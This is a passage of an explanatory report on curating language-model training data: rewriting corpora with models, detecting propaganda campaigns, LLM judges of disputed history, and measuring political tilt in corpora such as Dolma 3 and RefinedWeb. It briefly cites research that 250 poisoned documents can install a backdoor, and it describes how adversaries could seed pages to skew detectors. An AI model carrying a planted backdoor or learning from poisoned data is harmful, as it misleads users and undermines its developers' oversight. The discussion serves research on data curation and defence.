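Developers also use models to rewrite text. After the main stage of pretraining, Olmo 3's developers trained the model on a smaller, more selective mixture of 100 billion tokens. About 6% of it was Reddit discussions that GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, had turned into multiple-choice questions. Another 3% was questions that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 had written about Wikipedia passages. The developers kept both sets because they improved test scores.

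A multiple-choice question needs a correct answer. If two Reddit users argue about how many people died in a famine, the rewriting model has to pick one figure, write a question that avoids the dispute, or write one about what each user claimed. Picking one figure is the simplest option, and it presents a disputed figure as fact. The developers chose forums on academic subjects, where most questions have an answer, so this may not happen often. When it does, neither user would recognise the result as a removal, because the topic is still there.

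### What the large laboratories disclose

All these examples come from unusually open projects. Penedo and colleagues describe data curation at other developers as a set of "closely guarded trade secrets", and note that the makers of Llama 3 and Mixtral did not publish their training data, even though anyone can download the models.

Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, covering models up to about the end of 2024, for any account of how developers filtered harmful text. They found nothing on the subject in the reports for Claude, GPT-4, Grok-2, DeepSeek-V3 and several others. Google's report on Gemini mentioned filtering harmful content in line with the company's policies, without giving the rules. The survey sorted the methods it did find into eight types, none of which is specifically a filter for propaganda or disputed history. (It was looking for harm to vulnerable groups,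 so it could have missed one.)

The documents that accompanied major models in 2025 were not much more informative. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 mentions deduplication and classification, and OpenAI's for GPT-5 mentions filters for personal information and harmful content. Neither company's description of its training data includes a rule about propaganda, state media or contested sources. The companies may have no such rule, or they may keep it private. TildeOpen's developers are an exception. They explained why they had dropped the Pravda sites and some Russian-language pages, so critics can dispute their reasons.

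### Musk's plan to correct the record

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has been much more open about wanting to change what a model learns. In June 2025, days after publicly rebuking Grok for an answer about right-wing political violence, he announced on X that the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and that xAI would then retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained far too much garbage. He also asked users to post "divisive facts" for Grok's training, by which he meant things politically incorrect but true.

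Other developers already rewrite training text with models, but mostly to change its form, whereas Musk wanted to change its claims. He is right that the web is full of errors, but Grok was trained on that same web. It would need some other standard of truth to overrule a source, and his post did not name one. If Grok classified the schoolteacher's toll as an error, it could replace her figure with the official one. A researcher who compares a filtered corpus with the archive can at least see that the schoolteacher's essay is missing. A rewritten corpus might still include the essay, but with a number she rejects in place of her own.

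xAI released Grok 4 the following month. Its model card lists internally generated data among the training sources, which could mean rewritten web pages, invented mathematics problems or both. In October 2025 the company launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by Grok, and this is the closest thing to a corrected corpus that the public can read. Anyone can compare its articles with Wikipedia's, but the comparison can't show whether xAI has trained a model on them.

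## Can a detector tell a campaign from a sincere minority?

Ordinary filters aren't designed to detect campaigns, and Graf and colleagues found that planted comments pass them about as often as sincere ones. A developer who wants to remove propaganda specifically needs a detector, a program that scores each page for signs of an organised campaign and flags those above a threshold. But pages by sincere writers show many of the same signs.

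| Signal | How a program can measure it | Honest text with the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate text | Long runs of words that several pages share | News agency reports, petitions |
| Sudden growth | New pages on a subject per week | Breaking news, anniversaries |
| Shared hosting | Common servers or domain registrations | Small exile newspapers that use the same cheap host |
| Anonymous authorship | No byline, hidden ownership | Dissidents |
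| Departure from consensus | How improbable a language model finds the text | New scholarship |

Misjudging whether copied text comes from a campaign does little harm if the developer keeps one copy, as ordinary deduplication does. When 5,000 people post the same petition on their own pages, deduplication loses slightly more information than it would with a news report, because a model can no longer learn from the copies how many people backed the petition. The harm is much greater if the developer treats copying as proof of a campaign and deletes every copy.

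### Timing, hosting and surprise

Most research on suspicious timing concerns social media, where a platform records who posted what and when. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) point out that the usual methods link accounts that act alike and pick out the tightest clusters, but such clusters exist even among unrelated accounts. They asked instead how surprising the timing would be if everyone were acting independently. The answer depends on the baseline used for normal behavior. One of their baselines preserves each account's daily routine. Another draws its timing from everyone who reacted to the same item, so people who all respond to a viral post within the hour no longer look suspicious.

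In tests on 26 known influence operations, how detectable most kinds of coordination appeared depended on the baseline. The search methods also returned statistically significant clusters when they missed the actual operation. Iannucci and colleagues cite an earlier study in which apparent coordination between states disappeared once the researchers added ordinary accounts for comparison.

The size of a group matters too. Iannucci and colleagues score each pair of accounts by how unusually close together they act, so that independent pairs average zero and colluding pairs average some higher number, the signal. If *k* of *n* accounts collude and *k* is fairly small, no test is reliable when the signal is below about

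√(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1))

Among a million accounts, this limit is about 0.2 for a group of 400 and 0.85 for a group of thirty. The schoolteacher's thirty former pupils would have to be about four times as synchronised as a ministry's 400 accounts before anyone could reliably detect them. This makes small campaigns harder to detect as well as small groups of dissidents. A developer with a web archive has even less evidence, since an archived page carries the date of the crawl but often no reliable date of writing.

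Shared hosting and anonymity count most heavily against people with little money and powerful enemies. A dozen exile newspapers may share a server because one company offers cheap protection against attacks, while a ministry can afford 400 separate hosts. The platforms' definitions don't solve this. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior" to Facebook, whose 2018 definition covered groups that work together to mislead others about who they are. The thirty pupils, with their invented names, would fit that definition. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) separates coordination, inauthenticity and harm, and reports that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling whether it is authentic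 or harmful.

A case from the war in Gaza gives an idea of how much advocacy such methods can sweep up. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, searched 4.5 million tweets, mostly from late 2023, and identified 11 coordinated groups with 541 accounts. The widely shared misleading claims came from only three of the groups. The other eight were mainly engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. (The researchers checked 191 heavily shared posts, so those eight may have spread falsehoods that fewer people saw.)

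Departure from consensus is the signal most likely to flag new scholarship. One measure of it is perplexity, or how improbable a text is under a language model. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) calculated it for more than two million papers published just after the models' training data ended. The papers with the highest perplexity were unusually common among both the most celebrated and the most discounted work, so a filter that dropped them would lose some of both.

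In the humanities, by contrast, the least surprising work was the most celebrated and cited. But citations measure how a field receives a paper, and a field can be slow to accept a correction, so this finding doesn't by itself justify a developer's dropping surprising history.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a developer has 1,000,000 pages, and a campaign has planted 1,300 of them, or 0.13%, the same share that Graf and colleagues estimated for planted comments. The detector catches 90% of the planted pages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, which would be a very good result for such a hard task.

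Planted pages flagged: 0.90 × 1,300 = 1,170

Honest pages flagged: 0.01 × 998,700 = 9,987

Planted share of all flagged pages: 1,170 / (1,170 + 9,987) ≈ 10.5%

The detector catches 90% of propaganda and wrongly flags only 1% of honest pages, and the developer could truthfully advertise both rates. But honest pages outnumber planted ones by 768 to 1, so about nine in ten of the pages it removes are honest.

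The 1% is also an average. Suppose 2,000 of the honest pages sincerely express the same view as the campaign. They make the same arguments and cite the same events, so the detector flags 20% of them, and the corpus loses 400 sincere pages expressing that view. The detector also removes 9,587 of the other 996,700 honest pages, or slightly under 1%.

The minority's opponents could exploit this. A government that wants to keep the schoolteacher's death toll out of future models could publish thousands of crude, repetitive pages that support it. Developers who used those pages as examples of propaganda would train their detectors to flag her pages too.

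The developer can set a stricter threshold, so that the detector flags a page only when there is more evidence against it. The table adds two invented thresholds to the original one.

| Threshold | Planted pages caught | Planted pages left in | Honest pages flagged | Flagged pages from the sincere minority | Planted share of flagged pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,261 (97%) | 39 | 29,961 (3%) | 800 of 2,000 | 4% |
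| Original | 1,170 (90%) | 130 | 9,987 (1%) | 400 of 2,000 | 10% |
| Strict | 780 (60%) | 520 | 999 (0.1%) | 80 of 2,000 | 44% |

Moving from the original threshold to the strict one keeps 8,988 more honest pages, including 320 from the minority, and lets in 390 more planted ones. Losing the 8,988 pages would be trivial for the corpus as a whole, at under 1%, but the 320 are 16% of everything the minority has written. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 520 remaining planted pages would do. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor, but there is no comparable figure for a disputed death toll.

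People could review the flagged pages before anyone deletes them. At five minutes each, 11,157 pages would take about 930 hours, which a large company could afford. But the Olmo 3 corpus had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, and the same rates would flag about 108 million of them.

### When nothing in the text looks wrong

A more careful reader would avoid some of these mistakes, but judging pages by content has limits. An honest page and a planted one can have the same wording, and then no reader could tell them apart. A text can also do harm without containing anything a reader would object to.

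Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the second problem in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*. They found that a social bias can pass from one model to another through synthetic (model-written) text, even when the text never mentions the group concerned. The researchers filtered out every example in which they detected a direct or indirect reference to the group. Models trained on the remaining text still gave more stereotyped answers about that group, while their scores on tests of general ability barely changed. Someone reading each example individually would have had no reason to reject any of them.

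The study covered training on synthetic text after pretraining, so it isn't evidence of how web pages about a famine affect a model during pretraining. It still matters for curation because developers already train on large amounts of text that models have written or paraphrased.

Cho and colleagues also tried a statistical test on whole datasets. It flagged 15 of the 24 biased datasets and none of the 12 clean ones. With so few clean datasets, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as one in five. The test also works only if the user already knows which bias to look for.

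### Models as judges of disputed history

A developer could also have a language model read each page and decide whether it distorts the past, but the model's standard of what is normal comes from its training text. *Same question, different history* (2026) cites earlier findings that models' default opinions follow those of particular populations, and that their answers to global surveys lean towards American and European positions. A new model trained on the filtered corpus would learn from text selected by the earlier model's standard.

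The most relevant test is in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026), which covers 500 contested events from 45 countries. The researchers wrote two accounts of each event, one based on mainstream scholarship and one on a documented distortion. Five models then wrote about the events in formats such as textbook passages and museum labels, and three other models judged by majority vote whether each answer was closer to the mainstream account. Depending on the model, between 10.6% and 31.6% of answers failed when the request was neutral, and between 80.7% and 96.9% failed when it asked for the distorted version.

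For a developer choosing a filter, the judges' performance matters more than the writers'. One judge failed 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers and another failed 28% of the same answers, so they must have disagreed on at least a fifth of them, and one judge was wrong each time. In a sample of 30 answers, the judges' majority verdict matched the human raters' 86.2% of the time. Ortu and colleagues do not divide the remaining errors into missed distortions and false alarms, and no professional historian took part.

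The judges could also check answers against both accounts of each event, but nobody has such a reference for billions of web pages. Under the marking scheme, an answer that presented the two accounts as equally valid counted as "false balance". That label is right for the Holocaust, but in the schoolteacher's case, where the registers are genuine and the arithmetic is unreliable, giving both figures may be the most accurate answer.

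Tests on atrocities suggest that models are less dependable when an event is less documented. Ulloa, Zucker and colleagues (2025), in *From prosthetic memory to prosthetic denial*, asked five models about common denialist claims concerning four atrocities. The models were generally accurate on the Holocaust but inconsistent on the Cambodian genocide, where they were more likely to accept a denialist framing. Makhortykh, Vziatysheva and Sydorova (2026), in *High-Risk Memories?*, asked three chatbots 74 questions about Second World War atrocities in Ukraine, in three languages. Even the best combination of chatbot and language fully matched the expert baseline only about half the time. The chatbots also did worse on lesser-known massacres than on general questions about the Holocaust. These were products from September 2023, and current ones are surely better.

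The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ran a much larger test. Its *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covers more than 25,000 chats. According to JNS, a Jewish news service, the scores ranged from 80 out of 100 for Claude to 21 for Grok. In one task, researchers asked models to summarise an article denying the Holocaust and write talking points to support it, and gave higher scores to models that refused and explained why. This task measures how often a model goes along with denial, but not how often it would reject a historian's honest correction.

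These tests give rough rates for only one kind of error. None measured how often a judge mistakes honest revision for denial, the error that would remove the schoolteacher's essay. Researchers could measure this fairly simply by mixing scholarly papers that revise a death toll with denialist texts about the same events, and counting how many of each a judge rejects. The papers would have to be newer than the judge's training data, because a model may already know which older revisions historians came to accept.

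Claims about recent events are also hard for models to judge. *CANDY* (2025), a test of models as fact-checkers of Chinese misinformation, found that they often failed to recognise that their knowledge was out of date, which produced factual inconsistencies on 75% of a sample of time-sensitive items. A detector with that weakness could flag an accurate report of a new event as false. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* recommends giving models a curated database of evidence. That would probably reduce such errors, but whoever chose the evidence would then decide what counts as true.

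Many of these tests used small or old models, and the best current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But a developer with billions of pages to check is likely to use a small, cheap model, as Penedo's team did for FineWeb-Edu.

### What each approach costs smaller languages

A developer can judge who published a page and how the text spread, rather than what it says. These are usually better grounds for removal. An outlet that a developer has wrongly flagged can produce evidence of its ownership and staff, whereas an author flagged for an opinion has to win the historical argument. The developer can also limit how much one operator contributes, so a false alarm need not erase anything. But this approach misses a lone liar with an ordinary website, and it favours publishers with the money and legal safety to identify themselves.

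Content judging is especially risky in smaller languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five models as judges across 25 languages. The models' consistency between languages averaged about 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was particularly poor in languages with few resources, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. Combining several judges helped, but *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, found that researchers commonly rely on a single judge and trust its verdicts too much.

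Language choice can also determine whose consensus a judge applies. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that answers in different languages agreed almost perfectly on the Holocaust in Romania. But on the population history of Transylvania, which Hungarians and Romanians dispute, the Hungarian answers scored only 0.38 for agreement with the overall consensus. A developer who treats that consensus as neutral will find far more "distortion" in Hungarian pages than in Romanian ones.

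Provenance rules have their own drawbacks. If a language has only four news publishers, a limit per operator that is harmless in English could remove most of its journalism. Its newspapers may also share a host, or depend on one agency for foreign news. Copy detection is safer because it doesn't require a model trained on the language, although it may need help splitting text into words in a language such as Khmer, which doesn't put spaces between them. It will still miss translated copies, such as those the Pravda network publishes.

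Doing nothing is harmful too. Ulloa and colleagues cite estimates that 20% of web content is in English and 0.12% is in Khmer. A thousand machine-translated propaganda pages would be a tiny share of the English pages about a major war, but they could outnumber all other Khmer pages on the subject.

A developer could set a separate limit for each language and pay people who read that language to check the flagged pages. Checking is easier for small languages. If a language has 20,000 pages in the corpus, the detector in the worked example would flag about 220 of them, which one person could read in three days.

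## Does curation give training data a political tilt?

Most complaints about biased training data are about left and right. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant when models discussed contentious topics. One popular explanation is that developers filter out conservative text. Perhaps they do, but a slant in the answers could come from any of three places:

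- The pages that crawlers collect may favour the left before anyone filters them.
- Filters may remove more right-leaning text than left-leaning text.
- Post-training may push a model to the left whatever its corpus contained.

These claims call for different remedies, though people often treat them as one. If the web itself has more text on one political side than on the other, a developer who stopped filtering would still end up with a tilted corpus.

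### Counting left and right

The most detailed count comes from Ceron and colleagues, who posted their study in September 2025 and later extended it to the data behind Olmo 3. They randomly sampled each corpus, including 200,000 documents each from RefinedWeb and The Pile, an older collection of web pages, books and academic papers. To check that these samples were large enough, they sampled an earlier Olmo corpus twice. The left-leaning share was 4.1% in a sample of 100,000 documents and 4.3% in one of 200,000.

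Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left, right or neutral. A document was neutral if it had no political content or no evident lean. If one model labelled a document neutral and the other labelled it left or right, the left or right label was used. If one labelled it left and the other right, Gemma 4's label was used.

| Data | What developers used it for | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
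|---|---|---|
| Dolmino 3 | Later, more selective stage of Olmo 3's pretraining | 1.66 |
| Dolma 3 | Main stage of Olmo 3's pretraining | 1.77 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 2.55 |
| Preference data | Teaching Olmo 3 which of two answers is better | 4.46 |
| Fine-tuning data | Teaching Olmo 3 to follow instructions | 6.28 |

By this measure, all six lean left, but most of the text is neutral. In RefinedWeb and The Pile, about 95% of documents were neutral, and these were mostly about topics like Python code, arithmetic and cancer research.

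The ratios are much less exact than two decimal places suggest. The researchers tested the two models on news articles that people had already labelled. Each model recognised about half of the left-leaning articles and about 70% of the right-leaning ones, so the true ratios may be higher than the table shows.

Mistakes on neutral text could have the opposite effect. An earlier version of the study used a different model, Llama 3.1, which labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles as left and 5.5% as right. At those error rates, a corpus of only neutral news would appear to have about 2.6 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Llama can't have made mistakes that often on ordinary web pages, because it gave only about 5% of them any political label, but some of the apparent tilt could still come from such errors. The earlier and latest versions also report almost the same ratios for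 RefinedWeb and The Pile. If the team reused the earlier counts for these two corpora, part of the gap between them and Olmo 3's corpora could come from the change of classifier.

The instructions to the models also reflect a particular view of where the political centre lies. They list "death tax" as right-leaning and "estate tax" as left-leaning, but "estate tax" is the tax's official name in the United States. Under these instructions, a technical guide for accountants would contain a sign of left-wing bias.

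As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the political documents came from. Among documents they could match to a list of 94 popular US outlets, left-leaning outlets supplied 85.9% in RefinedWeb, 84.6% in Dolma 3 and 79.9% in Dolmino 3. But 74 of the 94 outlets lean left, so the share would be 79% even if every outlet contributed equally. The earlier version corrected for this by giving more weight to the rarer right-leaning outlets. The same correction would reduce the new figures to about 62%, 60% and 52%, which still suggests a left tilt in the first two corpora but almost none in Dolmino 3.

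### A tilt in the web, or in the crawl?

Developers had already filtered or selected all of these corpora, so none is the raw web. The same is true of C4, the corpus with the banned-word list. *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), by Jaebeom You and colleagues, covers 15 politically sensitive topics in C4, using a language model to judge documents from the viewpoints of several invented people. The researchers found that C4 leans strongly left on social questions such as gender equality, abortion and LGBTQ rights, and is fairly balanced on economic ones.

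C4's word list is unlikely to have caused the lean in the result on LGBTQ rights, because a filter that removes gay people's writing should, if anything, have weakened it. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the lean was already in the crawl.

The economic result is harder to reconcile with the other study. In RefinedWeb, Ceron and colleagues found 1,153 documents opposed to free-market policies and 397 in favour. The two studies used different corpora, questions and labelling methods, so it isn't clear which better reflects the web. A single ratio for a whole corpus can also obscure large differences between issues. On restricting migration, RefinedWeb was nearly even, with 280 documents against and 234 in favour.

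A crawl also differs from the web because many publishers block crawlers. For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 rated news outlets. Among politically neutral outlets, 58% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Blocking was also much more common among outlets with a good record for accuracy (55.4%) than among those with a poor one (3.7%).

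The researchers also linked Twitter accounts to US voter registrations and used them to classify about 15,000 sites by who shared them. About 7% of sites popular mainly with Democrats blocked the crawler, as did about 7% of those popular mainly with Republicans, compared with 18.5% of sites with a mixed audience. In September 2022, before the chatbot boom, partisan and mixed sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler at similar rates.

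Blocking probably removes more from the political center than from either side. Between 2020 and 2025, the share of FineWeb's text from sites with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%, though Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the increase. The figure is based on each site's readers, not its text, so a recipe on a site that Democrats like would count as partisan. If the outlet ratings are reasonably accurate, blocking should make a crawl lean less to the left than the web does, because right-leaning outlets are the most likely to allow crawling.

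### Do filters add to the tilt?

In the table, the more heavily filtered corpora generally lean left less, the opposite of what we would expect if filters pushed a corpus to the left. Olmo 3's two corpora, which its developers filtered with a quality classifier, have the lowest ratios. RefinedWeb, whose developers relied mainly on a site list and rules about form, has a higher ratio. Within Olmo 3, the more selective corpus is slightly less tilted than the main one.

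However, the pattern was reversed for the previous model, Olmo 2. Its more selective corpus had 3.1 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 2.75 in its main corpus. Among the sites that supplied the most political text, highly ranked news outlets provided 7% of the right-leaning documents in the main corpus but only 1% in the selective one, while their share of the left-leaning documents rose from 11% to 14%. The right-leaning text in the selective corpus came almost entirely from blogs.

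These figures show that more filtering doesn't always mean more tilt. They can't show what any particular filter did, because the selective corpora combine filtered pages from the main corpora with material from other sources, such as multiple-choice questions that a model wrote from Reddit threads.

The policy positions in the corpora are very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 (1 would be perfect agreement), and Ceron and colleagues infer from this that curation has little effect. The inference is weak because RefinedWeb and the Olmo corpora share DeepMind's rules on length and repetition. If those rules removed more right-leaning than left-leaning text, they would do so in all of these corpora, and the corpora would still look alike.

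*Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022), a study of high school newspapers, comes closest to testing a filter directly. The researchers compared the scores from their copy of GPT-3's filter with local voting, and newspapers from Democratic-leaning counties tended to score higher. In a statistical model covering 968 schools, a higher Republican vote in 2016 was associated with lower scores even after controlling for home values, education and rural population. Once the model included the vote, home values and rural population no longer had a significant effect.

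Gururangan and colleagues still think wealth and geography explain the scores better than the politics of the students' parents. Republican voting and rural life overlap too much for the data to separate them clearly. Politics could plausibly affect the scores because some of the filter's examples of good text came from links that Reddit users had shared. In 2016, 43% of Reddit's users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. But a county's vote is weak evidence of the politics of a student's article on the school football team, and newer classifiers learn from other examples.

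Two further studies have the right design but didn't measure political tilt. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran several filters on the same pages, but counted mentions of men and women. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compares models trained on an unfiltered pool of web text with models trained on that pool after individual filters were applied. It reports that pretraining is surprisingly resilient to low-quality text. Nobody seems to have published a count of the left-leaning and right-leaning text in one crawl before and after filtering.

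### An experiment that would settle it

The arithmetic of such a count is simple. A filter changes the ratio of left to right only if it keeps a larger share of one side:

ratio after = ratio before × (share of left-leaning pages kept ÷ share of right-leaning pages kept)

Suppose a crawl has 20,000 left-leaning pages and 10,000 right-leaning ones, a ratio of 2. A length rule that keeps 60% of each side deletes 12,000 pages but leaves the ratio at 2. If a quality classifier then keeps 12% of the remaining left-leaning pages and 10% of the right-leaning ones, 1,440 and 600 pages are left, and the ratio rises to 2.4. The classifier removed most pages on both sides, but it added a leftward tilt because it kept a larger share of the left-leaning ones.

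To run the experiment, a researcher would take a random million pages from one crawl, extract the text and label every page before any filtering. The researcher would then apply a developer's filters one at a time and record which pages remained after each. For deduplication, the researcher would have to search the whole crawl for copies, because a page in the sample may have duplicates outside it.

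If one side lost more pages, the researcher should then compare pages of similar length, on similar topics and from similar kinds of site. A filter may remove more conservative writing because more of it is on blogs, not because of its politics. The effect on the corpus is the same whether the cause is the politics or the kind of site, but a developer would fix it differently. People with different political views should also check a sample of the labels.

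A million pages would probably be enough to measure how filtering changes the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning pages. If 3% lean left, 1.5% lean right and the filters keep 4% of each, about 1,200 left-leaning and 600 right-leaning pages would remain, which is enough to estimate the change to within about 10%. Ceron and colleagues report that labelling 100,000 documents took about a day on one graphics processor, so a million would take about ten days.

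To test whether a change in the ratio affects answers, the researcher would then train several models, some on unfiltered text and others on an equal amount of filtered text, and ask them all the same political questions. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* already compares filtered and unfiltered training this way, so adding the questions would be a small extension.

The schoolteacher's claim about the famine is neither left nor right, and a filter could be fair to both parties while removing every page that disputes the official death toll. To apply the experiment to contested history, a researcher would have to label pages by the death toll they support instead.

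### Do models follow their data?

A tilted corpus matters only if models pick up the tilt. Ceron and colleagues tested this with 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one supporting free childcare. They put each statement to a model in 72 versions and collected 2,160 answers. The model's stance on a statement is

(times it agreed − times it disagreed) ÷ (times it agreed + times it disagreed)

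A model scores 1 if it always agrees with a policy and −1 if it always disagrees. The researchers gave each corpus a similar score, based on how many documents supported or opposed the policy. They then compared models with corpora on eight policy issues and found an average correlation of 0.88.

That is a strong correlation, but it rests on only eight data points. For a single correlation of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. The choice of issues also makes a high figure likely. In the study's scheme, the left supports four of the policies, such as environmental protection, and opposes the other four, such as restricting migration. Any model that leans left on all eight will therefore correlate with any corpus that does, even if it never trained on that corpus. Since the corpora are so alike, a model's answers should match other developers' corpora almost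 as well as the one it trained on.

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) compared eight models with five corpora on 32 US Supreme Court cases about subjects such as abortion and voting rights. For each case, they searched the corpora for relevant documents, and a language model scored how far each document supported the Court's decision. One Olmo model had a correlation of 0.63 with Dolma, the corpus it was trained on. But most of the other models also correlated with Dolma, including GPT-4o, whose training data OpenAI does not disclose.

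Xu and colleagues also compared the models with surveys of the American public. GPT-4o and the two Olmo models were significantly closer to the corpora than to the people surveyed. The larger Llama 3 model had a correlation of 0.53 with the nearest public equivalent of its training data and 0.48 with Democratic voters, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Experiments that change the training data give better evidence of cause and effect. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), Shangbin Feng and colleagues trained existing models further on partisan text, and the models shifted towards the side that had written it. This agrees with the experiment in which Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 on scripted Chinese news. Both experiments used high concentrations of one side's text, so neither shows how much a model would shift if its corpus had two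 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

Feng's team also found that models with different leanings applied different standards to sources of misinformation and to hate speech against different groups. This matters when a developer uses a model as a filter. They considered filtering to correct political imbalance but warned that it risks censorship and could exclude people from political participation.

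### What post-training adds

Olmo 3's fine-tuning and preference data have the highest left-to-right ratios in the table, which suggests that post-training is the main source of the tilt, but these datasets contain little political text. Olmo 2's fine-tuning data had an even higher ratio, yet of its 193,447 documents, only 2,863 leaned left and 242 leaned right. Some of the left-leaning text may also be ordinary safety training. Common topics in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "inclusive", "harmful" and "respect", which seem to come from examples of an assistant refusing to insult people.

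According to Ceron and colleagues, models mostly lean the same way politically before and after post-training. The lean is weaker before post-training because the models often contradict themselves. Post-training makes their answers more consistent, which makes an existing lean easier to see, but the study can't show whether it also makes the lean stronger. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' political leanings and their post-training data.

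Developers can, however, deliberately change a model's politics through post-training. For *PoliTune* (2024), researchers had a language model grade social media posts for how strongly they expressed right-wing or left-wing views, then used the selected posts to align other models with one side. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, cites research showing that fairly cheap fine-tuning can move a model to the left, the centre or the right. Ceron and colleagues cite other attempts that had only limited success.

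Most of the tilt in open models probably doesn't begin in post-training. Commercial developers may use much more political material at that stage, so this may not be true of the chatbots that most people use.

### Tilted compared with what?

In all these ratios, the neutral point is one left-leaning document for each right-leaning one, but neutrality can be defined in at least four ways that give different answers. The choice of definition matters in practice in the United States, where the government has a neutrality rule for the models it buys.

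The simplest baseline is an equal number of documents from each political leaning. *POLITICS* (2022), which presents a model for detecting political ideology, collected about 3.7 million US political news articles and discarded more than a third so that left, centre and right contributed equally. This makes sense when the aim is to teach a model to recognise ideologies. To balance a general corpus with RefinedWeb's ratio, a developer would have to drop 56% of the left-leaning documents or show the model each right-leaning one more than twice.

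Repeating the right-leaning documents might not please conservatives, because it would make a model more familiar with creationism than with conservative economics. In Olmo 2's more selective corpus, prominent right-leaning sources included Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, and mainstream conservative newspapers were nearly absent.

Including equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents works even less well for history. The restoration of East Asian empires was one topic that Ceron and colleagues found in political documents. According to summaries written by GPT-5, the right-leaning documents gave a revisionist account sympathetic to those empires, and the left-leaning ones stressed historical atrocities. A developer who balanced the two would give both accounts equal weight, regardless of the evidence for each.

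Another possible baseline is the electorate. In one of the cases that Xu and colleagues used, 53.6% of Americans surveyed agreed with the Court that states could not ban religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. Support was 77.4% among Republicans and 29% among Democrats. A corpus that matched the public would have slightly more text for the decision than against it. This baseline has democratic appeal on questions of value, but pollsters have asked about only a tiny fraction of the subjects in a corpus, and most of a chatbot's users may live in other countries. Public opinion is also a poor way to establish facts, because if the schoolteacher's compatriots all learned the official death toll at school, most of them will believe it even if it is wrong.

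On factual questions, expert consensus is a better guide, but following it can look like bias on a left-right scale. The classifier's instructions associate progressive positions with regulation, and the left-leaning documents on climate change appealed to scientific authority more than the right-leaning ones did. A corpus that closely followed climate scientists might therefore be rated left-leaning. The Manhattan Institute recommends that AI systems be accurate about facts and neutral about values. That division is sensible, but many historical disputes involve both. How many people died in the famine is a factual question, while whether to call it a crime is partly a moral one. Strictly following experts would also mean leaving out the schoolteacher's claims until she had convinced them.

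Developers could also accept the web as it is, so that nobody has to decide how much space each side deserves. But the web overrepresents people with the time, money and freedom to publish, and a crawl overrepresents publishers who allow crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting the sample to make up for publishers who block crawlers, which would bring a corpus closer to the web but also reproduce whatever tilt the web has.

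Ceron and colleagues conclude that developers should document the political composition of their data rather than try to balance it. An earlier version of their paper suggested removing heavily politicised text before training, which would also remove much of what people have written about wars and famines. Xu and colleagues likewise want developers to publish datasheets describing a dataset's sources, filters and known biases, and want the law to require independent audits.

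Documentation is the better choice for now, because balancing requires a baseline that people don't agree on, and documentation lets each critic apply their own. But it leaves any tilt in place, and someone who gets a slanted answer is unlikely to look up a datasheet. The labels in the datasheet would also depend on assumptions, as the "estate tax" example shows. A developer could address this by publishing the share of left-leaning and right-leaning pages that each filter kept, together with the labelling instructions and a sample of the pages, so that people who reject the labels could redo the count with their own.

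## What do governments want removed from training data?

Governments can impose a political baseline through a national standard, a purchasing rule or a ban, whereas researchers who disagree about the right baseline can publish their counts and let each reader choose one. China, Russia, the United States and the European Union have all objected to what models learn or repeat, but only China has a rule specifying which political content developers must remove from training data. Chinese and Russian commentators call the text they object to "poison", and apply the word to material that most Western developers routinely train on, such as Wikipedia.

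### China's 5% limit

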